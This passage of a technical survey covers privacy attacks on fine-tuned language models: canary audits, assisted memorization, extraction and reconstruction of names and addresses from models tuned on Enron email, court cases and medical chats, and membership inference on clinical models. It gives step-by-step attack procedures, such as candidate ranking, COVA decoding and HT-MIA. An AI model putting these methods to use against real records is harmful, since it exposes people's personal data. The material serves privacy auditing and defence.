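Mitchell and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, tuning the learning rate for each rank. The membership experiments on natural text hadn't varied rank in isolation. Models with higher ranks reached the same detection rate with fewer copies and memorized stranger text. The most detectable canaries had temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 at rank 4 and 2 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning on ten copies, even random tokens were almost perfectly detectable. LoRA may therefore protect unusual records more than ordinary ones. The results in *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025)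 are consistent with this. In differentially private training, new-token canaries gave useful estimates mostly with full fine-tuning and not always with LoRA.

### Timing, other canaries and the prompt

How well a model memorizes a canary depends on more than the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary's response also contained a customer's name and a random four-digit code. The table shows how the median exposure, which can be at most 13.29, changed while the number of copies stayed fixed.

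| Copies | Change | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | From a run where every canary has 4 copies to one where the number varies | 3.36 → 13.29 |
| 8 | From the first fifth of training to the last, constant learning rate | 3.68 → 13.29 |
| 8 | From the first fifth of training to the last, falling learning rate | 8.76 → 1.32 |

Canaries inserted late in training score high under a constant learning rate because little training remains to overwrite them. If the learning rate falls towards zero, late canaries barely change the weights, and early canaries score higher.

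The researchers leave open why other canaries have such a large effect. Frequent canaries may teach the model that a name in this format goes with a stored code, which would make the rarer codes easier to learn. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes choosing canaries that affect each other little, because interference between canaries weakens audits that rely on a single training run.

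Whether the prompt contained the code had the largest effect. When the code was absent and the model had to produce it from memory, 16 copies were enough to bring median exposure to its maximum. When the prompt contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, in tests where the code was hidden. The model had learned to copy from the prompt, and when the researchers put a different code there, it always wrote the new one. A model that can copy the code already gives it a probability near 1, so the gradient is close to zero and training does little to make the model memorize it.

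A model may therefore learn little about a phone number if it only rewrites a doctor's draft letter that contains it, but it has to store the number if it must supply it itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating a low score in the first case as a guarantee. When the prompt contained the code in disguise, for example as binary digits, exposure was usually between the two extremes.

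### Adding other people's data

Canary experiments usually measure what a model remembers about a record it trained on. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how one person's data affects the leakage of another's. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia passages, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on those passages. After each 10% of training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and searched its output for the addresses. This attack doesn't require knowing any part of the record.

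The model didn't output some addresses soon after training on them, but did at a later checkpoint. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they observed. An audit run right after the model trains on a person's data could miss such an address.

Further training alone didn't reliably make the addresses extractable. For four of them, the team repeated the later part of training seven times each with fresh data, and the address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials. Text containing the same names seems to trigger the effect. The team found 177 cases of assisted memorization, removed later training text that contained names from those addresses, and retrained. After that, all but ten of the addresses stopped appearing.

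This is good causal evidence for the role of the later text, but weaker evidence for the role of the earlier exposure. Many work addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model might sometimes guess one it has never seen. An experimenter could measure how often this happens by keeping the later text and leaving out the address.

In a second experiment, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models from the same base. The first was trained on 10% of the addresses, the second on the same 10% plus another 10%, and so on. With random sampling, the team extracted about 7.5 times as many addresses from that first 10% using the last model as using the first. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more addresses leaked more of the older ones.

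One possible reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often in response to unrelated text, which gives every stored address more chances to appear. Whatever the cause, a person's risk can rise even when their own record hasn't changed.

### Removing data

Deleting records can also expose others to extraction. Borkar and colleagues extracted as many addresses as they could with their fixed prompts, always taking the model's most probable next token. They deleted those addresses from the dataset, fine-tuned the base model again on the rest, and repeated the attack. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first attack had not extracted. The same prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds. Earlier work on image classifiers had found the same pattern and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer of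 exposed records uncovers another.

Randomly deleting 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining involves some randomness, so the team trained five more models as controls, without deleting anything. The models with deletions consistently revealed more new addresses than the controls did.

The newly exposed addresses had low perplexity under the original model, so it was probably already close to producing them. A simple explanation is that if the model always writes the most probable address after a given prompt, deleting that address lets the second most probable one take its place. A developer who honours one person's deletion request should therefore also test whether the retrained model reveals other people's data.

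### How well canaries represent real records

Planted records give clear evidence about themselves, but real records differ from them in ways that can raise or lower the risk. A phone number may appear in hundreds of email signatures, each time with slightly different surrounding text, while a canary usually appears as identical copies. Unlike a random code, a diagnosis may be partly predictable from the symptoms in the same letter.

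Mitchell and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between real and artificial canaries by planting both real Enron emails, held out from the training data, and artificial text. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails, trained a second model on those, and ran the plain ratio attack on the second model. With ten copies of each canary in the original data, the attack found 12.3% of the real emails, 32.7% of the fake emails written at temperature 2, and 2.4% of the random strings, all at a 1% false-positive rate. The choice of canary could make leakage look almost three times as high as for real emails, or about a fifth as high. With three copies instead of ten, the detection rate for even the temperature-2 canaries fell to 2.4%, so an audit with ten copies may be a poor measure of leakage for an email that occurs once.

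These ratios may not hold for an attacker with direct access to the fine-tuned model. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues (2025) found that the best canaries for auditing a model differ from the best ones for auditing the text it generates.

The right canary depends on the purpose of the test. New tokens and other extreme canaries suit a developer who wants to know the worst case or compare two training methods. A developer who wants to estimate the risk to patients' phone numbers would do better to plant fake numbers in realistic letters, about as often as real ones occur. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, use random strings that already occur in training sets, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web links, as canaries. An auditor can generate any number of alternatives in the same format and compare them with the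 real string, without planting anything or retraining the model.

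## Recovering personal information from models tuned on email and legal records

Extraction trials test whether an attacker could recover details that were already in the fine-tuning data, such as names in court rulings and addresses in company email. Recovering these details is closer to what a client or patient would call a leak than recovering a planted canary, but it is harder to tell where the model got them. A fine-tuned model may produce a correct name because it trained on the record, because the base model had already memorized the name, or because the name was easy to guess.

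### What the attacker starts with

Lukas and colleagues defined three attacks on PII, which differ in what the attacker already knows. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on its files, and one file contains the sentence "Ms Weber sued her landlord in Graz." An extraction attacker starts with nothing from the file. A reconstruction attacker has the sentence without the name, perhaps from a redacted court document, and an inference attacker also has a list of possible names, such as the landlord's tenants.

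Extraction yields names without their context, but a name alone can still cause harm. If everyone in the training data is a cancer patient, for example, a name reveals that person's diagnosis.

Inferring a person's name from a list of candidates is closely related to membership inference. An attacker who can pick the correct name has also shown that the sentence containing it was in the training data. Using a membership test to find the name is harder, because the test would have to distinguish two sentences that differ only in the name. Still, Lukas and colleagues found that, for a GPT-2 model tuned on court cases, the sentences with the highest membership scores were also the easiest to reconstruct.

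### Proposing and ranking names

For extraction, Lukas and colleagues let the model write freely from an empty prompt and ran software that tags names on the output. Their reconstruction attack has more steps:

1. Fill any other blanks in the sentence with the best guesses of a public language model.
2. Give the target model the text before the blank and sample a number of continuations.
3. Collect the names in those continuations as candidates, 64 of them in the main experiments.
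4. Put each candidate into the blank, compute the target model's perplexity on the whole sentence, and choose the candidate with the lowest.

An earlier attack, called TAB after the autocomplete key, filled the blank with the model's most probable continuation of the text before it. Ranking whole sentences also uses the text after the blank. Suppose the sentence is "The applicant, Mr ___, lives in Izmir." After "The applicant, Mr", the model gives "Brown" a log-probability of −8 and "Kaya" −9, so TAB chooses Brown. The rest of the sentence has a log-probability of −24 after Brown and −20 after Kaya, which brings the totals to −32 and −29. If the two names have the same number of tokens, the ranking method chooses Kaya.

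A correct answer in this example can mislead, because the model could guess Izmir from Mr Kaya's Turkish surname without having trained on his case.

For this reason, Lukas and colleagues didn't count names that the base model could already produce or guess. For extraction, they excluded every name that appeared in 50,000 texts sampled from the original GPT-2. This also excludes some real leaks, for example when a private person in the files has the same name as a film star.

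### Results on GPT-2

The 2023 experiments used three datasets: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of health-care providers. The table gives the results for extracting people's names from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) trained without scrubbing or differential privacy. Recall is the share of the dataset's names that the attacker obtained, and precision is the share of the names the model generated that were in the dataset.

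| Dataset | Extraction: recall | Extraction: precision | Reconstruction | Inference, 100 candidates | Inference, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 29.6% | 18.3% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 35.4% | 12.7% | 50.5% | 34.1% |
| Health-care reviews | 13.6% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 28.3% | 15.6% |

The extraction figures come from 15,000 samples, or about 4 million tokens. On the court cases, precision was 50% after the first 500,000 tokens and fell to 30% as sampling continued, so the names a model generates most often are the most likely to be real. Sampling from the smallest GPT-2 recovered only 9.4% of the names in the court cases.

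The Enron training set contained about 106,000 distinct names, compared with about 16,000 in the court cases, so the same number of samples could cover only a smaller share of the names in the emails. Low recall on the emails therefore isn't good evidence that the model memorized less.

The ranking attack reconstructed about three times as many names from the court cases as TAB did (18.3% against 5.8%), and about seven times as many from the emails (12.7% against 1.8%). Emails often name the recipient in the first line, where TAB has almost no earlier text to use. The ranking attack was limited mainly by how often it found the right candidates. When the right name was among the candidates for an Enron email, the attack chose it about 70% of the time. Since its overall success rate was 12.7%, the right name must have been among the candidates in only about a fifth of cases.

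In the inference attack, the attacker chooses from a list of names that includes the right one. The 70.1% accuracy on court cases is the most alarming result in the table, since random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. But the wrong names were drawn at random from the same dataset. Ninety-odd of the names listed with Mr Kaya's may not have suited a resident of Izmir, and choosing from a list of his neighbours would be much harder.

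Lukas and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given sentence was in the training data of the same court-case model, and their shadow-model attack reached an AUC of 0.96. By the same measure, almost none of the sentences the model generated from an empty prompt appeared to come from its training data. The model was leaking names inside new sentences, so a search for copied passages would miss them.

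### Repeated names

Names that occur more often in the training data leak more often. Lukas and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship on all three datasets, in which a name that occurred twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the model's output. Some names that occurred only once leaked too.

One would expect a linear relationship from a model that has learned how frequent each name is, even if it hasn't stored any particular record. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found that copying of whole passages grew faster than linearly with the number of copies in the training data, but they studied models trained from scratch. Lukas and colleagues don't explain the difference.

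Repetition is a practical concern for developers because names and addresses recur unintentionally. Names in the Enron set occurred about 12 times each on average, in greetings, signatures and forwarded threads. Removing duplicate emails would leave most of those repetitions in place.

### The same attack on newer models

Reconstruction works better on models more recent than GPT-2. In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models for three epochs on samples of the court cases and emails. They gave the model the whole redacted text, rather than only the text before the blank, and told it to write the text out again with the blanks filled. They repeated this 40 times for each missing item and ranked the candidates by loss.

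On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their first choice was right for 25.7% of the missing items in court cases and 33.3% in emails. Lukas and colleagues' method, run on the same models, reached 13.2% and 19.1%. Even the smallest improvement in the comparison nearly doubled the older method's accuracy, so the 2023 figures understate what an attacker can do today.

These percentages cover places, dates and organizations as well as people, and Meng and colleagues didn't discard items that the base model could fill in without fine-tuning. Places were much easier to recover than people's names, probably because a few large cities account for so many of them. The mix of items also distorted the effect of repetition. On a third dataset of synthetic texts, accuracy peaked for items that occurred twice and then declined, because people's names made up a growing share of the more frequent items.

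Meng and colleagues also tried using the base model to rank the candidates, as membership attacks do. Subtracting the base model's loss from the target model's made the results worse, lowering accuracy on the court cases from 25.6% to 19.7% for Llama 3.1. Their best formula, which gives the base model less influence, improved on the target model's loss alone by about one percentage point at most. This makes sense because an attacker wants the right answer, and the base model's general knowledge of which names go where helps to find it. An auditor measuring what the private dataset leaked has to remove the effect of that knowledge.

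### GPT-3 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Developers who fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's service usually can't see how the training works or what protections it includes. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) tested for such leaks in Curie, a version of GPT-3, using two tasks built on the Enron emails.

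In the first task, the model learned to sort emails into seven folders. In the training data, a separator marked the end of each email, and the folder's name followed. The attackers left the separator out, so the model kept writing text. They sent 1,800 prompts, half of them blank and half random snippets from the web, and removed everything that the untuned GPT-3 also produced. What remained included about 256 items of PII from the training emails, which was 4.1% of the PII in the dataset, at a precision of 2.5%.

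Only 51 of the 256 "pieces of PII" were people's names. The rest included organizations such as KPMG and C-SPAN, cities, dates and sums of money, few of which would identify anyone. The experiment shows that a model sold as a classifier can still write out pieces of its training data, but the count of 256 overstates the harm.

For the second task, an email assistant, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 149 emails to write the body of a message from its subject line. When they gave it the training emails' subject lines, five times each, its output contained 27.8% of the PII in the dataset. With subject lines from other emails, its output contained 26.3%, so an ordinary user writing about something else would have seen nearly as much of the PII.

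This time the researchers did not remove what the untuned model produced, because most of the output was obviously about Enron. But that doesn't prove the information came from the 149 emails. If GPT-3's pretraining data included other Enron emails, a prompt in the style of an Enron email could have produced the same names.

### Old and new memorization in the Enron emails

The Enron emails became public after a federal investigation of the company. Researchers use them widely because hardly any other large collection of real business email is available, and they have ended up in pretraining data for the same reason. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that trained on the emails. The model, without any fine-tuning, generated an average of 374 distinct addresses from the Enron collection when prompted 5,000 times with only a blank email header.

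Subtracting the base model's output would account for those 374, but it would miss addresses that the base model has stored and doesn't normally produce. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Janus Interface* that there may be many of these. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the names and addresses of ten Enron employees, then gave it the names of 1,000 others, and it produced the right address for 699. Prompts designed to get around the original model's refusals had produced none, so a researcher who subtracted the base model's output would have wrongly attributed all 699 to the ten training examples.

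Some of this recovery was guesswork, because many addresses at the company follow a pattern such as john.smith@enron.com, which a model can learn from ten examples. To see how much the pattern matters, the team trained GPT-2 models on the emails and then on Wikipedia text until they seemed to have forgotten the addresses. Fine-tuning the largest model on 30 examples then raised the share of all addresses it produced from about 0.1% to 35.2%, but the share of those outside the enron.com domain rose only from about 0.2% to 3.7%.

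Guesswork may not fully explain GPT-3.5's results, however. A Llama 2 model, probably pretrained without the emails, recovered none of the addresses even after 100 examples. If the pattern were enough, the model should have guessed at least a few.

Three years later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on Enron names and addresses, then on unrelated text, and finally tuned small LoRA adapters on name-and-address pairs that the models had made up. Adding these adapters to a model that had once trained on the target addresses raised recovery from 42% to 63%, but adding them to a matched model that had never trained on those addresses made no difference. The increase must therefore have depended on the earlier exposure, not just on learning the format of an address. The effect was much weaker when names and answers were paired arbitrarily,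 so it may depend partly on general patterns the models had learned about the addresses.

Fine-tuning a model on some Enron emails may cause it to reproduce others it saw in pretraining, which is a practical problem for studies that use these emails. This effect resembles the assisted memorization that Borkar and colleagues observed within a single training run. Researchers could check for it by searching the model's output for addresses that occur only in Enron emails outside the fine-tuning set. If those addresses appear, some of the apparent leakage comes from pretraining. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-2's pretraining data included the emails, so there is some doubt about the 2023 results on email.

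### Synthetic people in medical and legal conversations

The surest way around this problem is to fine-tune on newly invented personal details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, did this with two sets of chatbot conversations, one medical and one legal, based on real questions and answers from Reddit. For each question, they invented a person with a name, date of birth, email address, phone number and home address. These people matched whatever the questions revealed about their authors, such as age or smoking habits.

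A language model then extended each exchange with tasks that use these details. A patient might look for a nearby clinic or want help emailing a doctor, and a legal client might need a court filing. The details appear in the assistant's replies, the only part that counts towards the training loss. On average, each person had 2.7 medical conversations or 2.5 legal ones.

The researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came after five epochs. The attacker always knows the target's name and tries to find that person's city, email address or date of birth. This is harder than collecting any email address the model writes, because a real address that belongs to someone else counts as a failure.

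Furukawa and Oprea varied what else the attacker knows:

- **Redacted record:** the assistant's original reply up to the missing detail, without other PII.
- **Summary:** one or two sentences about the person's symptoms or legal dispute.
- **Keywords:** the same information in fewer than ten words.
- **Demographics:** background such as age, gender, race or profession.
- **Typical text:** the general subject and format of the dataset, with a generic problem such as a headache.
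- **Name only:** nothing else.

The attacker uses this knowledge to write the beginning of a sentence, such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is", and searches for the most probable completions.

### The COVA search

Standard search methods can discard the right answer early. Beam search, for example, builds candidates one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings. Suppose the true birthday is 12/31. If "12/1" is more probable than "12/3", the search may drop "12/3" and never reach "12/31", even if "12/31" is more probable than any complete date beginning with "12/1".

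Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA (coverage-aware decoding), gives unpromising beginnings more time:

1. Extend every unfinished candidate with all the plausible next tokens. The method makes two lists, one of the top *k* tokens and one of the tokens that together hold most of the probability, and uses the shorter.
2. Discard anything that can't be a valid city, address or date, and move complete answers to a separate list.
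3. Let the pool of unfinished candidates grow to 500 before cutting it back to the best 300.
4. Stop when no unfinished candidate can overtake the weakest answer on the list.
5. For cities and dates, re-rank the top answers to correct for generic guesses.

The correction is necessary because a model tends to name big cities whoever the person is. COVA compares the answer's log-probability after the target's name with its log-probability after a generic opening such as "The city is":

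$$\text{score}(C) = \log p(C \mid \text{target prompt}) - \log p(C \mid \text{generic prompt})$$

Suppose Houston has a log-probability of −3.0 after the person's name and −2.8 after the generic opening, while Gainesville has −5.0 and −8.0. Houston is more probable after the name, but subtracting the second value from the first gives Houston a score of −0.2 and Gainesville a score of 3.0, so Gainesville ranks first. The name makes Gainesville about 20 times as probable and Houston slightly less probable. Both log-probabilities come from the fine-tuned model, so the attacker doesn't need the base model.

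When the attacker had only a name from the medical data, COVA found the right city within 50 guesses for 15.7% of targets, compared with 8.6% for the best standard method. For email addresses, the figures were 15.9% and 10.1%. These improvements came from COVA's wider search. The correction for generic guesses can't have caused them, because it only reorders the top 10 cities or the top 20 dates, which doesn't change which answers make the first 50, and the researchers didn't use it for email addresses.

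Giving the model eight examples of public figures' details first, a technique other researchers have used to extract pretraining data, mostly made extraction less successful. It cut COVA's success rate to 5.0% for cities and 8.0% for email addresses.

### What fine-tuning added

Success within 50 guesses is hard to interpret without the base model's results on the same prompts. Furukawa and Oprea ran every attack on both the base and fine-tuned models and reported the difference. They also excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the base model output for nearly every target. The table gives the share of targets in the medical data for whom the right answer was among 50 guesses, before and after fine-tuning.

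| Attacker's knowledge | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0.0% → 2.6% |
| Keywords | 12.2% → 19.8% | 11.3% → 21.0% | 0.3% → 0.4% |
| Name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0.0% → 0.2% |

When the attacker had only a name, the base model could also recover about half of the email addresses and more than two thirds of the cities that the attack found. The legal data shows even more clearly why the base model's successes need to be subtracted. Name-only attacks found 36.0% of the legal clients' cities, more than twice the medical figure, but the base model already found 30.4%. Fine-tuning added about 5 percentage points in both datasets.

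A few keywords about someone's symptoms were as useful to the attacker as the redacted record for finding email addresses. People are more likely to know that a colleague has stomach trouble than to have their chat history, so an attack using keywords is a more realistic threat than most of the attacks on GPT-2.

Subtracting the base model's results removes the effect of earlier memorization, but not everything the fine-tuned model learned from other people's records. One program generated all the email addresses, so a model that had learned its patterns would guess anyone's address better. Learning which cities are common in the data would likewise improve its guesses about cities. With typical text about a headache, which contains nothing about the target except the name, the gain on cities was 14.7 percentage points, as large as with the redacted record. Either the familiar format helped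 the model recall the right person's city, or it led the model to list cities from the dataset. Attacking invented people whom the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning set would show which explanation is right. Without that test, the differences are better read as an upper estimate of how much these attacks recovered because the model had memorized individuals.

Dates of birth provide the clearest evidence of memorization because a name gives almost no clue to the date, but they were also nearly impossible to recover. If the people were between 20 and 80 years old, there are about 21,900 possible dates, and 50 random guesses would succeed 0.23% of the time. The name-only attack succeeded 0.19% of the time. The attack that used the redacted record succeeded 2.6% of the time, roughly eleven times the rate expected by chance, so the model had retained something about the dates, but not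 enough to help an attacker much.

Knowing someone's background raised the rate to 1.5%, but an attacker who knows a person's age can already narrow the birth date to about a year. Listing any 50 days of the right year would succeed about 14% of the time without the model.

### Model size, repetition and Gemini

Larger models leaked more in this setting too. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and only five guesses, fine-tuning raised the recovery of email addresses by 13.8 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 4.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter version, but recovery fell slightly in the 3-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 had results similar to Qwen's at about the same size. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model leaked very little, and the researchers don't explain why.

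How often a detail was repeated in the training data had no consistent effect on its recovery. Furukawa and Oprea grouped the details by how often they occurred and found different patterns for cities and email addresses in the two datasets. All their counts were below ten, whereas earlier studies went up to about 100, so the range may have been too narrow to show a trend. The attacker's goal also differs from that in the earlier studies. A frequent address is more likely to appear somewhere in a model's output, but the attacker here needs the model to connect it with the right name.

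Furukawa and Oprea also attacked a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, after five epochs of fine-tuning on the medical data. Google's interface returns log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable next tokens and can't score an answer the attacker supplies, so they searched among those 20 and skipped the correction for generic guesses. With a name and 50 guesses, the attack found 13.2% of email addresses, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning, and 8.1% of cities, up from 2.9%. They didn't report results for dates of birth on this model.

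The gains were about the same as for Qwen, which suggests that keeping the weights secret does not make a closed model safe on its own. However, the attack relied on log-probabilities, so a service that returned only text would have blocked this version of the attack.

### What fifty guesses are worth

If the rates for Qwen held for a clinic with 1,000 real patients, an attacker who knew all their names and made 50 guesses for each would have 50,000 possible email addresses. About 159 would be right, but the attacker could have got about 79 correct addresses from the base model, which wasn't trained on the clinic's data. The attacker couldn't tell from the results which patients' lists contain the right address, or where on the list it is. With five guesses per patient, 46 of 5,000 addresses would be right, compared with 25 from the base model.

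The harm depends on whether the attacker can check the guesses. An attacker can easily email 50 guessed addresses, and the ones that don't exist will bounce, although a working address may belong to someone else with the same name. A phone directory might confirm a city. A date of birth is harder to test, since a bank or clinic that uses it to verify callers is unlikely to allow 50 attempts.

Outside information can also remove most of the guessing. Someone who has a redacted court file and knows the handful of people it could be about needs the model only to rank those people, not to produce a name. Given 100 candidates for each court case, Lukas and colleagues' inference attack picked one and was right 70% of the time, on a model far weaker than Qwen or Gemini. A low recovery rate from names alone is therefore weak evidence of safety if redacted versions of the same records are in circulation.

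## Audits of models tuned on clinical text and source code

Furukawa and Oprea used medical conversations about invented people, but other researchers have attacked models trained on real hospital notes, published case reports and source code from real software. Much of this text is boilerplate, so it is harder to tell whether a model has leaked something private or only repeated standard text.

### Names and diagnoses in BERT

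Early clinical audits concerned BERT, a 2018 model trained to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on either side, rather than to write from left to right. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model trained on its notes.

In one audit, researchers continued BERT's training on 1.25 million notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records. Before training, they gave each patient a random name from US census data so that the name itself gave no clue to the patient's illness. They then put a patient's name into a template sentence with a blank for the condition, tried each of 2,672 conditions there, and ranked them by how well the model predicted them.

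In 52.9% of comparisons, the smaller BERT ranked a condition the patient had above one the patient didn't have (an AUC of 0.529). The larger BERT had an AUC of 0.667. But ranking conditions by how common they were in the notes, without using the patient's name or the model, gave an AUC of 0.933.

A more elaborate attack scored much higher, but mostly because it learned which conditions are common. The team trained a classifier on BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition, and it reached an AUC of 0.946. When they removed the name, the AUC rose to 0.956. Separate classifiers for individual conditions, which couldn't use differences in how common the conditions were, had AUCs between about 0.44 and 0.58.

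Only 10.2% of these notes mentioned the patient's name, and only 0.3% of sentences contained a last name. Lehman and colleagues therefore trained another model with the patient's name added before every sentence, but its AUC was only 0.541. A model trained only on sentences linking names to conditions reached 0.784, again below the frequency ranking.

Lehman and colleagues also had the models generate text. Among sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had the condition in 23.5% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the original BERT, which had never seen the notes. They leave open whether this was memorization. The average patient had 29.5 conditions, many of them common, so a model that had only learned which conditions are common among intensive-care patients would often be right.

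### Why masked models leaked little

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, compared BERT with GPT-2 and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained each model for four epochs on hospital notes and measured the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

The strongest attack used the size of the gradient in each layer and was trained on 20% of the members and non-members, with correct labels. Even with this help, its advantage was at most about 7 percentage points, on GPT-2, which corresponds to 53.5% accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Its advantage was lowest on DistilBERT, at about 2 points.

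They attribute the lower leakage of masked models partly to the random masks. BERT learns to predict only the hidden words, and an attacker doesn't know which words those were, so a new random mask will mostly test the model on words it never had to predict in that sentence. Lehman and colleagues used three fixed masks per sentence. If each mask hid the usual 15% of words, a particular mention of a name had only a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of being hidden at least once. GPT-2, by contrast, has to predict every token in every epoch.

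These results are therefore weak evidence about today's clinical models, nearly all of which generate text from left to right. The attacks by Jagannatha and colleagues also didn't compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, so even the figure for GPT-2 is probably too low.

Two of their other findings have held up better. Averaging the loss over all of a patient's notes gave the attacker a larger advantage than testing single passages. For most models trained for more than one epoch, patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses were also more exposed, as the theory of fine-tuning predicts for unusual records.

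### Which weights memorize medical text

In the thesis *AI Safety* (2024, appeared online in 2025), Savine used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on about 3,000 descriptions of drug side effects, averaging 36 tokens each. The descriptions came from PHEE, a dataset of published case reports and biomedical literature. Savine then attacked the model by comparing each text's likelihood under the fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the base model.

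Each attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the layer attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. The table gives the attack's AUC after three epochs for each matrix that LoRA changed.

| Adapted matrix | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Key | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
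| Output | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The choice of matrix affected leakage more than the rank did. A rank-1 adapter on the value matrix leaked more than a rank-4 adapter on the query matrix, which has four times as many weights. However, avoiding the value and output matrices as a defence may reduce accuracy. In the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, adapting either of them gave better accuracy on a database-query task than adapting the query or key matrix.

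With adapters on all four matrices, leakage stopped rising at a rank of about 50. Savine suggests this is because useful changes to the weights have a low rank. Another possible reason is that the adapter already had more than enough capacity to store the training set, which has only about 110,000 tokens, or roughly 550,000 bits at 5 bits per token. A rank-50 adapter on these matrices has 52 million weights and could store about 50 times that many bits, even at the lowest estimate of 0.53 bits per weight.

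Savine also tested extraction by planting extra copies of one record, prompting the model with the record's first half, and checking how much of the second half it reproduced. With 16 copies, a rank-1 adapter on the output matrix, and a low temperature of 0.1, the model perfectly completed a sentence about serotonin syndrome, including the names of all three drugs. At a temperature of 0.5, it reproduced only a fifth of the missing text. The sentence describes two patients in a published case report, so Llama-2 may have seen it in pretraining.

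Exact matching can also miss a leak. In another example, the record ended in "maternal nimesulide use" and the model wrote "maternal use of nimesulide". The output scored 54%, although it contained all of the medical information.

### The hard-token attack

The attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, called HT-MIA, is closely related to EZ-MIA. It also needs token probabilities from the target model and the base model, but it selects tokens by how improbable they are, and it ignores the size of the changes:

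1. Compute the probability of every token in the record under both models.
2. Keep the *K* tokens to which the target model gives the lowest probabilities. *K* is a fixed share of the record's length, within a minimum and a maximum.
3. Compute the share of these tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the base model.
4. Flag the record as a member if the share exceeds a threshold.

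In one example, fine-tuning raised the probability of about 91% of the hard tokens in a text from the fine-tuning set and 70% of those in a text outside it. The increase in the second text comes from domain gain, since a model trained on clinical notes gets better at predicting words such as "seizure" in anyone's notes.

Longer notes should be easier to classify because they supply more hard tokens. If each hard token in a member rises independently with probability *p*, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the member's score falls to the threshold τ or below:

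$$P(\text{score} \le \tau) \le e^{-2K(p-\tau)^2}$$

With *p* = 0.91 and a threshold of 0.805 (halfway between the two examples), the limit is 33% for 50 hard tokens and 1.2% for 200. Real tokens aren't independent, so an attacker would need more of them to reach these limits.

The table compares HT-MIA with the loss attack and with the ratio of the two models' losses. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

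| Dataset and model | Loss | Loss ratio | HT-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius, GPT-2 | 0.535, 1.3% | 0.533, 1.2% | 0.568, 1.8% |
| Asclepius, Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.632, 2.2% | 0.682, 2.5% | 0.731, 4.8% |
| Asclepius, Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.633, 2.3% | 0.675, 2.7% | 0.735, 8.2% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes, GPT-2 | 0.624, 2.2% | 0.644, 2.0% | 0.698, 5.2% |
| Augmented Clinical Notes, Qwen3 | 0.810, 26.4% | 0.868, 28.4% | 0.884, 38.4% |
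| Augmented Clinical Notes, Llama 3.2 | 0.821, 31.5% | 0.864, 38.8% | 0.866, 42.5% |

HT-MIA's advantage is clearest at the low false-positive rate, but it isn't always the best attack. On film reviews, the loss ratio had an AUC of 0.959 against Llama 3.2, compared with 0.923 for HT-MIA. HT-MIA also weakens when the exact base model isn't available as a reference. When the reference for Qwen3 was a similar model from the previous generation, the true-positive rate on Augmented Clinical Notes fell from 38.4% to 27.7%.

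Neither medical dataset consists of confidential hospital records. Asclepius is synthetic, and Augmented Clinical Notes, as Savine describes it, combines patient summaries from an existing public collection with dialogues and structured data produced by GPT models. The results show that models can memorize text in the style of a clinical note, but the rates could differ considerably for a hospital's own files, which have abbreviations, copied passages and many notes per patient. On Augmented Clinical Notes, even the plain loss attack found about 30% of members in the two newer models, so they had probably overfitted.

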